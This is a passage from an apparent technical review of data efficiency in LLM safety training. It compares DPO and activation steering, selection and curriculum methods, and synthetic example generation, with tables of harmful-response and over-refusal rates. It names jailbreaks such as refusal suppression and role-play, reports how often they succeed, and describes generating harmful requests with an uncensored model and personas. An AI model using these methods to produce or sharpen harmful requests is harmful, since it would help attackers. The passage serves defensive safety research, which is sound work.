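The longest of these curves comes from Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. They compared DPO with activation steering, which leaves a model's weights alone and changes its internal activations while it writes an answer. The simplest form, contrastive activation addition (CAA), takes the average activation over safe answers, subtracts the average over unsafe ones, and adds the difference at one layer:

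$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{\bar{h}_{\text{safe}} - \bar{h}_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{safe}} - \bar{h}_{\text{unsafe}} \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. A second method, probe-based steering, trains a linear classifier to separate safe answers from unsafe ones and pushes along the direction the classifier finds. The third, flow-based steering, trains a small network to move unsafe activations towards safe ones in three steps, so the push can differ from one activation to the next.

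All the data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 63,094 pairs of answers. A filtered set keeps only the 5,406 pairs in which one answer is safe and the other unsafe. Guan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B with a jailbreak called refusal suppression, which tells the model not to use the usual refusal phrases. The untreated model answered 34.9% of the prompts harmfully. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after treatment.

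| Pairs | DPO, full set | DPO, filtered | Flow, full set | Flow, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 | 31.8 |
| 200 | 34.7 | 33.5 | 35.4 | 27.4 |
| 500 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 33.7 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 31.4 | 24.0 | 33.0 | 26.3 |
| 2,000 | 26.3 | 12.8 | 30.1 | 26.9 |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0 | 0.3 | 35.3 | 25.6 |
| 10,000 | 19.8 | – | 35.6 | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3 | – | 32.4 | – |
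| 40,000 | 12.2 | – | 36.5 | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9 | – | 35.3 | – |

The table omits CAA and probe-based steering because they had no effect. Their rates stayed between 34.0% and 35.3% at every size, with either set of pairs. An average over 100 pairs may be about as good as one over 60,000, in which case more data would only give a more precise estimate of the same unhelpful direction. Stronger steering did not reliably help either. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, strong CAA at one layer raised the harmful response rate from 38.8% to 61.8%.

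DPO depended heavily on the quality of the pairs. It did about as well with 2,000 filtered pairs as with 40,000 unfiltered ones, and far better with 5,406 filtered pairs than with all 63,094. Kumar and colleagues found that even the preferred answer in the full set is often unsafe, in which case DPO teaches the model to prefer one harmful answer to another. The filtered set also did better on Llama-3.1-8B, where the harmful response rate was 12.5% after training on the full set and zero after training on the filtered one. A developer who has 200 pairs for a rare category should therefore read them to check that the preferred answers are safe before looking for more.

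The DPO results in the top rows of the table reflect few training updates as well as little data. Each DPO update used 256 pairs and training made two passes through the data, so the model trained on 100 pairs got only about two updates, while the one trained on 63,094 got about 490. A model can't learn much in two updates, however good the data. The flow network made ten passes in much smaller batches, which comes to at least 125 updates on a single processor. Its lead over DPO at 100 and 200 pairs may be due as much to these extra updates as to any advantage with small datasets. Guan and colleagues say they measured fixed training recipes, not the effect of data alone. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered pairs doesn't have this problem, because both got the same number of updates at each size.

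The model that reached the 0.3% rate also refused 69.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 47.6% before training. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the filtered pairs reduced harmful answers to zero under two jailbreaks, while over-refusal fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%. If over-refusal must stay below a set limit, 5,406 pairs were plenty for Llama-3.1-8B but may have been useless for the other model.

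Averaged over these two models and Qwen2.5-14B, DPO with the filtered pairs cut harmful answers under a role-play jailbreak from 41.1% to 2.7%. Flow cut them only to 30.8%, with about the same over-refusal as DPO. But after further training on 20,000 ordinary instructions, the DPO models' rate of harmful answers rose to 43.6%. A number of examples that is enough at release may therefore be too few after a customer fine-tunes the model.

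### What a category's own examples add

Guan and colleagues also trained models on one kind of harm and tested them on others. They used 1,500 filtered pairs each for physical harm, toxicity (insults, manipulation and discrimination) and a general mix, but had only 787 for cybercrime. The table shows harmful response rates after DPO, in percent, averaged over three runs, with each category's own data in bold.

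| Model and test category | Before | General mix | Cybercrime (787) | Physical harm | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybercrime | 61.2 | 24.9 | **42.3** | 24.9 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, physical harm | 40.0 | 14.7 | 21.8 | **15.6** | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity | 13.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **3.1** |
| Qwen2.5-14B, cybercrime | 37.3 | 25.9 | **38.3** | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, physical harm | 36.0 | 27.6 | 33.3 | **25.3** | 27.6 |
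| Qwen2.5-14B, toxicity | 16.0 | 8.0 | 14.2 | 8.4 | **9.3** |

For physical harm and toxicity, training on a category's own pairs helped hardly more than training on the same number of pairs about something else. On Llama, 1,500 pairs about toxicity protected the model against requests involving physical harm almost exactly as well as 1,500 pairs about physical harm did. This is strong transfer, though both models were building on earlier safety training.

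Cybercrime is a stranger case because its own examples helped least. One reason is that there were half as many of them, which under a fixed recipe also means half as many training steps. Another is that the training pairs had to carry both the cybercrime and privacy labels, whereas the test prompts were about cybercrime and intrusion in general. A model could learn a lot about protecting personal data from such pairs and little about malware. With 67 test prompts, the 42.3% is also uncertain by about 12 points either way. So the result doesn't show that cybercrime examples are poor training data for cybercrime prompts, but it is a good reason to read a category's examples as well as count the ones with the right label.

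Steering transferred less well. On Llama, flow-based steering cut harmful answers about cybercrime from 61.2% to 48.3% with the general mix, but only to 60.2% with the toxicity pairs. CAA and probe-based steering mostly produced results close to the untreated model's.

### Why a total is a poor guide to one category

Five hundred safety examples spread evenly over the 19 categories of PKU-SafeRLHF come to about 26 each, and over the 44 of SORRY-Bench, about 11. Real datasets are uneven, so a rare category might have only two or three. Bianchi and colleagues did not label their examples by category and say they don't know whether their models remained more harmful in some categories than in others. A large drop in harmfulness after 500 examples could mean that a handful per category is enough, or that only the categories with many examples improved.

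Transfer makes the number for one category depend on all the others. A crude way to express this is to give each example of another harm a value $s$, relative to an example from the category itself:

$$H_c \approx A\,(n_c + s\,n_{\text{other}})^{-b}$$

Suppose a developer has 5,000 examples of other harms, and $b$ is 0.24. If $s$ is 0.1, those examples help as much as 500 from the rare category, and increasing the rare category's own examples from 10 to 100 cuts its harmful response rate by only about 4%. If $s$ is 0.001, they help only as much as five, and the same 90 new examples cut the rate by 37%. Nobody has measured $s$ for any category, and a single number is certainly too simple. It would be close to 1 for physical harm in Guan and colleagues' experiment, but it could be close to zero for a rule that depends on a company's policy, so writing new examples should help most there.

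The number of examples needed depends at least as much on the starting point as on the category. The table sorts the evidence by starting point, again with totals over all categories.

| Starting point | Safety examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 500 to 1,000 demonstrations (Bianchi and colleagues) | Large drop in harmfulness on plain requests |
| No safety training | 500 demonstrations (Del Pinal and colleagues) | 92.1% to 8.6% |
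| No safety training | Up to about 100,000 samples (*Llama 2*) | Worst answers still becoming rarer |
| Weakened by fine-tuning | 1 to 10 demonstrations (Zhang and colleagues) | Back to the original rate or below |
| Weakened by fine-tuning | 100 to 2,500 demonstrations (Djuhera and colleagues) | 7.5% to 13.7% at 2,500 |
| Intact | 500 to 1,000 demonstrations (Djuhera and colleagues) | 1.3% to 6.8% at each model's best size |
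| Intact, under a jailbreak | 2,000 to 5,406 filtered pairs (Guan and colleagues) | 34.9% to 12.8% and then 0.3% |

The two rows of demonstrations for weakened models seem to conflict because the studies used demonstrations differently. Zhang and colleagues repaired the model after the damage by training it only on one carefully chosen refusal. Djuhera and colleagues mixed randomly chosen examples into the damaging data, where up to 200,000 other examples worked against them. A developer who controls the last stage of training can use the first approach, which needs far fewer examples.

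Model size doesn't have an obvious effect. Bianchi and colleagues left open whether larger models need more examples. In Guan and colleagues' tests of refusal suppression, training on the same 5,406 pairs left the smallest model at 0.3%, the middle one at zero and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, at 4.8%.

The evidence supports only a wide range for a single category. A few dozen examples may be enough if the model already refuses most harmful requests and the new examples are mixed with hundreds of good examples of other harms. That estimate comes from dividing 500 to 1,000 examples among 19 categories, and it assumes that the rare category behaves like the average one. A category trained on its own can need far more. After training on 1,500 pairs about physical harm, Qwen2.5-14B still failed on a quarter of the physical harm prompts under a jailbreak. There is no published curve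 for a category that safety training never covered and that other harms don't resemble. A sensible first batch is 30 to 100 examples that someone has read, with their benign neighbours, and the developer should write the next 300 only if the harmful response rate is still falling.

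## Choosing and ordering the examples

A developer who can pay for only a few hundred new labels must choose which prompts to label. Choosing them well, and training on them in a good order, can reduce the number of labels needed. But most selection methods aim for good average performance, and some could discard a rare category without anyone noticing.

### Finding rare cases in real traffic

In active learning, a model helps choose the examples that people label next. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build a moderation classifier for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The current classifier scored a large random sample of real traffic. From this sample, annotators labelled some texts chosen at random, some with a high score for a category, and some with scores near 0.5,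 where the classifier was least certain. OpenAI then trained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process.

Using a classifier to choose which messages to label can save a lot of work. Someone who labels 10,000 random ChatGPT messages can expect to find about one with signs of psychosis or mania. If one in a hundred of the messages that a classifier flags does show these signs, labelling 10,000 flagged messages yields about 100 examples.

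Choosing examples by classifier score works only if the classifier can already detect the category to some degree. If it scores every message about a new harm near zero, none will be selected as likely harmful or uncertain, and only the random part of the sample can include them. A guard model that takes a written policy as input could provide the first scores. Examples chosen by the classifier will also resemble those it already detects, so the developer should draw test prompts from other sources too.

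### Covering as many features as possible

Active learning is a way to choose which examples to label. A developer who already has a large pool of prompts must instead choose which ones to train on. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a set of only 2,400 examples called Less is Safer. Half are harmful prompts with safe answers, chosen from a public set of about 19,000 called TRIDENT-Edge. The other half are harmless prompts that look harmful.

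Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to choose the harmful prompts. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of a few thousand numbers, which mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild this list from a few "features" chosen from a large set. Theirs has 131,072 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. Many correspond to a recognisable subject, such as biological weapons or loopholes in laws. A prompt counts as having a feature if any of its tokens activates that feature.

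The next step is to find the features related to safety. Let $p_j^{\text{safe}}$ be the share of prompts in the safety data that have feature $j$, and $p_j^{\text{gen}}$ the share in Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The feature's score is the difference in log-odds:

$$\text{Score}(j) = \ln\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}} + \epsilon}{1 - p_j^{\text{safe}} + \epsilon} - \ln\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}} + \epsilon}{1 - p_j^{\text{gen}} + \epsilon}$$

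The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents a logarithm of zero. Log-odds keep rare features visible because they respond to ratios. Suppose 0.2% of safety prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones have a feature for biological weapons, while 40% and 30% have a feature for questions about people. The difference in frequency is 0.19 percentage points for the weapons feature and 10 for the people feature, but the weapons feature has a score of 3.0 and the people feature has a score of 0.4.

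The score matters less than this suggests, because Li and colleagues keep every feature with a positive score and use the size of the score only to break ties. A score is positive whenever the feature is more common in the safety data, so a simple difference in frequency would keep the same features.

The selection step does more to protect rare features, because it counts each feature once, however few prompts have it. It is a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly takes the best prompt available at that moment:

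$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{\text{safety features in } x \text{ not yet covered}}{\text{words in } x}$$

Without the division by length, the algorithm would favour long prompts, which have more features. With the division, a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked 8th, while a 212-word prompt that repeatedly asks for a justification for violent protests ranked 18,773rd.

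Li and colleagues compared this rule with others by using each to choose 1,200 prompts from a related set, TRIDENT-Core. Averaged over six tests, the harmful response rate was 8.9% with their rule, 10.9% without the division by length, 12.2% with prompts from different clusters of meaning, and 13.1% with random prompts. Choosing prompts that cover as few features as possible gave 13.2%, about the same as random selection. If coverage explained the whole gain, that rate should have been much higher.

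The list of safety features is also noisy. It includes 70% of the features that TRIDENT-Edge activates, and a feature for pedicures has one of the highest scores, presumably because Alpaca hardly mentions pedicures. When a language model chose the safety features from their descriptions instead, the trained models were about equally safe but refused more harmless prompts.

Coverage is still a sensible goal for a rare category. The 1,200 selected prompts covered 91.7% of the safety features that the language model had identified, compared with 70.8% for a random set of the same size. But the algorithm doesn't prioritize a feature it has already covered, so a rare harm might get one or two prompts when it needs thirty. Nor does it ensure any prompts for a harm without its own feature. Li and colleagues trained the autoencoder further on safety text, which added features for stalking and money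 laundering but didn't consistently improve the results. They did not report results by harm category.

### How 2,400 examples compare with 262,000

To decide how many harmful prompts to include, Li and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had no safety training on 600 to 1,800 examples from TRIDENT-Edge:

| Safety examples | Harmful response rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
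| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 1,000 examples. The 2,000 harmful test prompts came from the same source as the training data, so these rates are probably lower than they would be on other prompts. The flat end of the curve is also weak evidence about rare categories, because a rate of 0.70% means 14 harmful answers, and those could be the answers to every prompt in a category with 14 test prompts.

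The researchers then compared the finished set with much larger ones, using the same training settings and several public tests. The table shows average harmful response rates and over-refusal rates as percentages.

| Training data | Llama, harmful | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen3.5-9B, harmful | Qwen3.5-9B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.1 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
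| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.1 | 47.8 | 4.2 | 35.3 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 2.8 | 40.4 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 3.9 | 37.4 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 28.5 |

Less is Safer has the best balance if harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts count equally. Even models trained on random subsets of the TRIDENT sets gave fewer harmful answers, but they refused about twice as many harmless prompts. For a severe harm such as biological weapons, a developer may not want to weigh the two errors equally.

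The TRIDENT sets contain no harmless prompts meant to prevent over-refusal, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of selection. A better comparison uses a model that Li and colleagues trained only on 2,400 selected harmful prompts. It gave 2.1% harmful answers and refused 56.5% of harmless prompts, while a model trained on 2,400 random prompts from the same pool gave 2.3% harmful answers and refused 52.1%. Selection hardly mattered at this size, and most of the advantage comes from the harmless prompts. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts, so the comparison with its full set is fairer. In that comparison, Less is Safer did better on both measures with under 1% of the data.

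### Refusals spread evenly over categories

Choosing the right safety examples seems to matter more when there are fewer of them. In *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added 50 to 1,000 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and trained Llama 2 7B on the mix. They first sorted the safety examples by behaviour. Some are refusals of harmful requests, some are safe answers to harmful requests, and others are answers to or refusals of harmless requests. In a test with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers most.

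They then had a language model assign the examples to harm categories and drew the same number of examples from each category. The table shows harmful response rates on jailbreak prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public test set.

| Safety examples | Random | Equal numbers per category | Equal numbers, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
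| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

With 150 examples, choosing refusals evenly across categories made the rate 7 points lower than random selection did. Matching that result with random selection would take about 200 examples, or 50 more labels, based on interpolation between the random results. By 1,000 examples, the advantage had shrunk to less than a point. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), another version of the same study, reports small gains on four other models with 50 and 100 examples.

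Both versions advertise a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% more data. The matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

Choosing equal numbers of examples per category helps a rare category get into the training set, provided the pool contains enough of it. A variant that picked the most typical examples in each category was less reliable. With 1,000 examples, its rate was 8.7%, worse than with random selection. Typical examples are similar to each other, so they may teach the model little about unusual requests.

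### Prompts the model gets wrong

Training a model to refuse a question teaches it little if it would have refused anyway. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DataRx* by asking three models harmful questions from Aegis, a public safety dataset. They called a question "easy" if the model refused and "hard" if it gave a harmful answer. Models trained on the hard questions later gave fewer harmful answers than models trained on the easy ones. Every question had the same one-sentence refusal as its training answer, so the difference must have come from the questions.

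DataRx turns this into a continuous score. It averages a model's activations over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers, which gives two reference points, $C_r$ and $C_c$, at each layer. For a prompt and answer with activation $h$, the refusal score is

$$s = \cos(h, C_r) - \cos(h, C_c)$$

averaged over all layers. DataRx computes this once with the dataset's safe answer and once with the model's own answer, then selects the prompts with the largest difference. It considers only harmful requests paired with refusals.

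The researchers fine-tuned models on seven ordinary tasks, such as maths and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They compared DataRx with the method of Pham and colleagues. The table shows average harmful response rates in percent.

| Safety data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
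| BeaverTails, equal refusals per category | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, equal refusals per category | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Training on random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than training without safety data did, probably because many of the dataset's answers are harmful. Llama and Mistral did better with random examples from Aegis than with the best examples from BeaverTails, so for these two models the choice of dataset mattered more than the selection rule.

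DataRx did best in every column. However, another table in the paper lists Llama's rates with DataRx as 17.2% on BeaverTails and 5.5% on Aegis, not 13.7% and 4.3%. A discrepancy of that size would not erase DataRx's lead of 9 to 14 points over equal refusals on BeaverTails, but it might erase the lead of 1 to 3 points on Aegis.

### Prompts where a refusal fades

Reasoning models sometimes seem about to refuse and then comply, which is another signal for choosing examples. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, based on its activations. On harmful prompts, several poorly aligned models' refusal scores were high for most of their reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

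The researchers ranked 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak by the size of this drop and trained two models on the top 700. Before training, the models' harmful response rates ranged from 19% to 38% on two tests. Training on the 700 examples lowered them to between 3% and 6%, close to the 1% to 2.5% reached by training on all 40,000. The comparison didn't include a random set of 700. Since 500 to 1,000 random examples greatly reduced harmfulness in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

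This method and the easy-or-hard test can both save labelling work, because they need only prompts and the model's own output. A developer can run them first and then pay experts to write answers for the selected prompts.

### How a filter can drop a rare category

Each of these rules could discard a rare category. The refusal filters used by Pham and colleagues and by DataRx are especially risky for self-harm, where a good answer is usually warm and helpful rather than a refusal. Keeping only refusals would remove the best examples and leave curt ones. One of DataRx's top-ranked prompts asks how to deface Mount Rushmore. The model's own answer already began by warning that this is illegal, but it scored as too compliant because it didn't sound like a refusal.

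DataRx also ignores categories when it ranks prompts. With a budget of 70 to 100 examples, one common category that the model handles badly could fill the whole set. Ranking by the drop in refusal score would leave out harms the model doesn't recognise, even though those categories most need their own examples. The refusal score never rises for these harms, so it can't fall.

Filters for label quality can have the same effect. Kumar and colleagues built the PiKacHHU dataset by cleaning PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where the "rejected" answer is often just the less helpful one. In one HH-RLHF pair, the user asks for a senator's home address and the rejected answer is a polite refusal. They had GPT-4o-mini judge both answers in every pair and kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. Of 92,840 pairs, 10,931 (11.8%) passed.

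At that rate, a category with 100 pairs would keep about 12. If the judge missed half of the harmful answers in that category, six would remain. When people checked 200 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers it had labeled safe. The judge's instructions covered dangerous content, hate, sexual material and harassment, but not political campaigning or unqualified professional advice. Those two categories make up 1.7% and 1.3% of the cleaned training prompts. The filter may have helped make them rare, though the paper doesn't give their shares before cleaning.

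| Selection rule | What it favours | When it could drop a rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Feature coverage (Li and colleagues) | Short prompts with new features | The harm has no feature of its own |
| Equal refusals per category (Pham and colleagues) | Refusals of harmful requests | The right answer isn't a refusal |
| DataRx | Refusals where the model complies | Common categories use up the budget |
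| Drop in refusal score (Yin and colleagues) | Harm that the model recognises but still helps with | The model doesn't recognise the harm |
| Safety judge (Kumar and colleagues) | A safe answer paired with an unsafe one | The judge overlooks the harm |

A developer can guard against filters that remove too many examples from small categories by counting the examples in each category before and after every filter, and by reading what was removed from the small categories. Ranking examples within each category is also safer than ranking them across the whole dataset. If a category has only 40 examples, someone can read them all.

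### Training from easy to hard

The order of the examples can matter too. Curriculum learning trains a model on easy examples before hard ones. Kumar and colleagues applied it to DPO in a method called Staged-Competence, which uses the same preference pairs as ordinary training.

They measure difficulty separately for each model. The untrained model answers a prompt, and a small embedding model converts that answer, the safe answer and the unsafe answer into vectors that represent their meaning. The pair's margin is

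$$m = \cos(e_{\text{model}}, e_{\text{safe}}) - \cos(e_{\text{model}}, e_{\text{unsafe}})$$

A high margin means the model's own answer already resembles the safe one, so the pair is easy. Kumar and colleagues sort all pairs by margin, divide them into three equal groups, and train the model on each group in turn, starting with the easiest.

Within each group, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually admits harder ones. After $t$ of $T$ steps, the share of the group available for training is

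$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1 - c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

with $c_0 = 0.01$. About half of the pairs are available after a quarter of the steps, and all of them at the end. Harder pairs therefore enter more and more slowly.

After each group, the current model becomes DPO's new reference model, so every pair in the next group starts with a weight of 0.50 again, however much the model has already learned.

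The schedule also changes how often the model sees each pair. Let $d$ be a pair's difficulty within its group, from 0 to 1. The pair becomes available after a fraction $d^2$ of the steps. If each batch is a random draw from the available pairs, then over training equal to five passes the model sees the pair about

$$5\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{du}{\sqrt{u}} = 10(1-d)$$

times. That is about ten times for the easiest pair, five for the middle one and less than once for most of the hardest tenth. A rare category whose pairs cluster at the hard end of a group could therefore get little training, so a developer should check where they fall.

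### Results by category

Kumar and colleagues trained three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed. They ran each method three times and tested the models on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. Staged-Competence reduced the average harmful response rate from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9%. Across five jailbreaks, the average fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2%, and accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by one to three points.

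Gradually adding harder pairs to the pool, without the three stages, lowered the rate by 9.7 of the 13.6 points. A fixed order from easy to hard lowered it by about 4 points, as did three stages with random order inside each. So most of the benefit seems to come from gradually expanding the pool, which also shows easy pairs more often.

The results by category are more useful here than the averages. GPT-4o-mini sorted the training and test prompts into categories, and the rates combine all three models.

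| Category | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 7.1% | 1.4% | 27.4% | 17.3% |
| Illegal activity | 21.6% | 2.6% | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| Physical harm | 8.3% | 1.9% | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 51.8% | 32.1% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Privacy violation | 9.8% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| Economic harm | 32.6% | 8.2% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
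| Fraud and deception | 36.2% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 24.2% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 11.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 19.3% | 9.3% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Political campaigning | 43.5% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 42.3% | 18.7% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| **All categories under 5% of training** | **29.7%** | **7.5%** | **14.0%** | **38.6%** |
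| **All other categories** | **16.5%** | **4.4%** | **86.3%** | **61.3%** |

Seven categories each had less than 5% of the training prompts. Together they made up 14% of the training set but 39% of the test set. Their harmful response rate fell by 22.2 points, compared with 12.1 points for the other categories. For malware, the rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8% with only about 155 training pairs and no new data.

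Proportionally, though, both groups improved about equally, by 75% and 73%. Without the "other" category, where it is often unclear whether an answer is harmful, the common categories fell 83%, from 13.8% to 2.3%. Staged-Competence therefore doesn't seem to favour rare categories. It made the models safer in general, and the rare categories had more room to improve.

Rarity also doesn't explain every difference between categories. Child sexual abuse had the fewest training prompts and no harmful answers with either method, although it had only about two dozen test prompts. Illegal activity had 26.1% of the training prompts, yet the model trained with standard DPO failed on it three times as often as on hate. Political campaigning and professional advice were rare and hard, and they remained the worst of the rare categories after Staged-Competence. Whether such requests are acceptable often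 depends on a company's rules, which a model can't learn just from a better training order.

The gains are also much smaller for models that still have their safety training. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original versions, whose harmful response rates after standard DPO were already between 0% and 6.7%. The largest improvement was from 6.7% to 3.8%, for Llama on SORRY-Bench.

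### When half the data isn't enough

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether putting the training data in a better order reduces how much of it is needed. The table shows average harmful response rates over the three test sets, from one run each.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all pairs | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Staged-Competence, 50% of pairs | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Staged-Competence, 75% of pairs | 10.3% | 16.1% |
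| Staged-Competence, all pairs | 11.4% | 4.0% |

Staged-Competence using three quarters of the pairs did better than standard DPO using all of them. With half the pairs, it still did better on Llama but did much worse on Qwen. Single runs are unreliable here. Qwen's rate with all the data was 4.0% in this run but averaged 13.3% in the main experiment, which used a slightly different split.

On a larger set of 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, Qwen trained with Staged-Competence on half the data had a rate of 24.4%, compared with 58.5% for standard DPO on the full set. The pairs came from only 4,617 prompts, nearly ten pairs each, so removing half of them may have removed few distinct situations. Staged-Competence helped Llama little even with all the pairs, lowering its rate from 72.2% to 65.6%.

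The researchers chose the smaller sets at random within each difficulty group, without regard to harm category. A category with 0.9% of the pairs would have about 80 in the full PiKacHHU training set and about 40 in the half-sized one. A developer who needs to train on fewer pairs could instead remove them only from the large categories.

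## Writing synthetic examples

Careful selection can't help much if the pool contains only a few dozen examples of a category. A language model can write thousands more in a few hours, but many will be repetitive, mislabelled or too mild, so most of the work is preparing the instructions and checking the results.

Suppose a developer wants to cover requests for help with stalking or controlling a partner, and has 40 real ones.

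### From a definition to a request

The developer first writes down what the category includes and excludes, because a generator given only the category's name may draw the boundary in the wrong place. A category for covert tracking, for example, would include secretly tracking a partner's phone, but not a couple agreeing to share their locations or someone asking how to find a tracker hidden in their car.

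Reading real cases improves the definition of a harm category. *Chinese Harm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from posts that broke the rules of a large Chinese social platform. Annotators reviewed 2,000 candidate posts for each category, such as gambling or fraud. Whenever a genuine violation matched none of the written rules, they added or changed a rule.

The 40 real requests can then serve as seeds, which are examples shown to the generator. The developer should set test prompts aside first, because a synthetic example based on a test prompt leaks it into the training data. A generator can also start from definitions alone. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard model for AI agents, Ant Group gave 74 open models the definitions of 185 security risks, then had them write variations on the first round's results.

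Ant Group's generators produced examples in pairs, a harmful request and a harmless one with similar wording. In the stalking category, a pair might be "How can I read my girlfriend's messages without her knowing?" and "How can I tell whether someone is reading my messages?" Without such pairs, a classifier could learn to treat any mention of reading someone's messages as harmful.

### Varying the person and the wording

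A model that gets the same instruction 1,000 times tends to repeat a few ideas. Developers therefore vary the user, the intent, the wording and the language separately. For example, 20 kinds of user, ten intents, five tones and four languages give 4,000 combinations to sample from.

*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used personas to generate varied harmful requests. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B generated scenarios for 14 harm categories, then described people who might appear in them, with jobs, personalities and histories. It also described people connected to these, such as a reclusive developer of phishing tools linked to a manipulative hacker. The model then wrote a harmful request in the voice of each person, so a politician's requests were formal and a cybercriminal's were technical. The researchers kept the requests that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe, removed near-duplicates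 in wording, and used GPT-4o-mini to write safe answers. This produced the 26,311 examples of TRIDENT-Core. TRIDENT-Edge, from which Li and colleagues selected their prompts, disguises such requests with jailbreaks.

To measure the value of varied wording, Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of 3,000 examples. One was a random sample of TRIDENT-Core, one contained the TRIDENT-Core requests that were most similar to each other, and one contained requests rewritten in simpler words. Before training, an average of 26.9% of the model's answers across seven tests got the worst possible harm score. The two less varied sets lowered this to about 19%, and the random sample lowered it to 12.3%. One of the tests came from TRIDENT-Core, but the random sample also did best on the other six. In another experiment, a model trained on only two harm categories was slightly safer in those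 two than a model trained on all 14, but less safe in the rest.

Liu and colleagues varied the author's age, job and education, the length of the post, and the tricks people use to evade filters, such as replacing "mother" with a similar-sounding word for "piano". They also told GPT-4o which written rule each post should break. It wrote 3,000 posts per category, and the researchers trained small classifiers on them. They scored these with

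$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of posts assigned to a category that belong there and $R$ is the share of the category's posts that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 is the average over categories.

Qwen2.5-7B reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 when GPT-4o wrote the synthetic posts with the rules, and 0.57 when GPT-4o wrote them without the rules. On fraud, the scores were 0.75 with the rules and 0.38 without. These figures probably overstate the value of rules, because the annotators wrote the rules while reading the pool of posts that the test set came from. The researchers also tried 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 posts per category, and most models stopped improving at about 3,000.

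### Critique and revision

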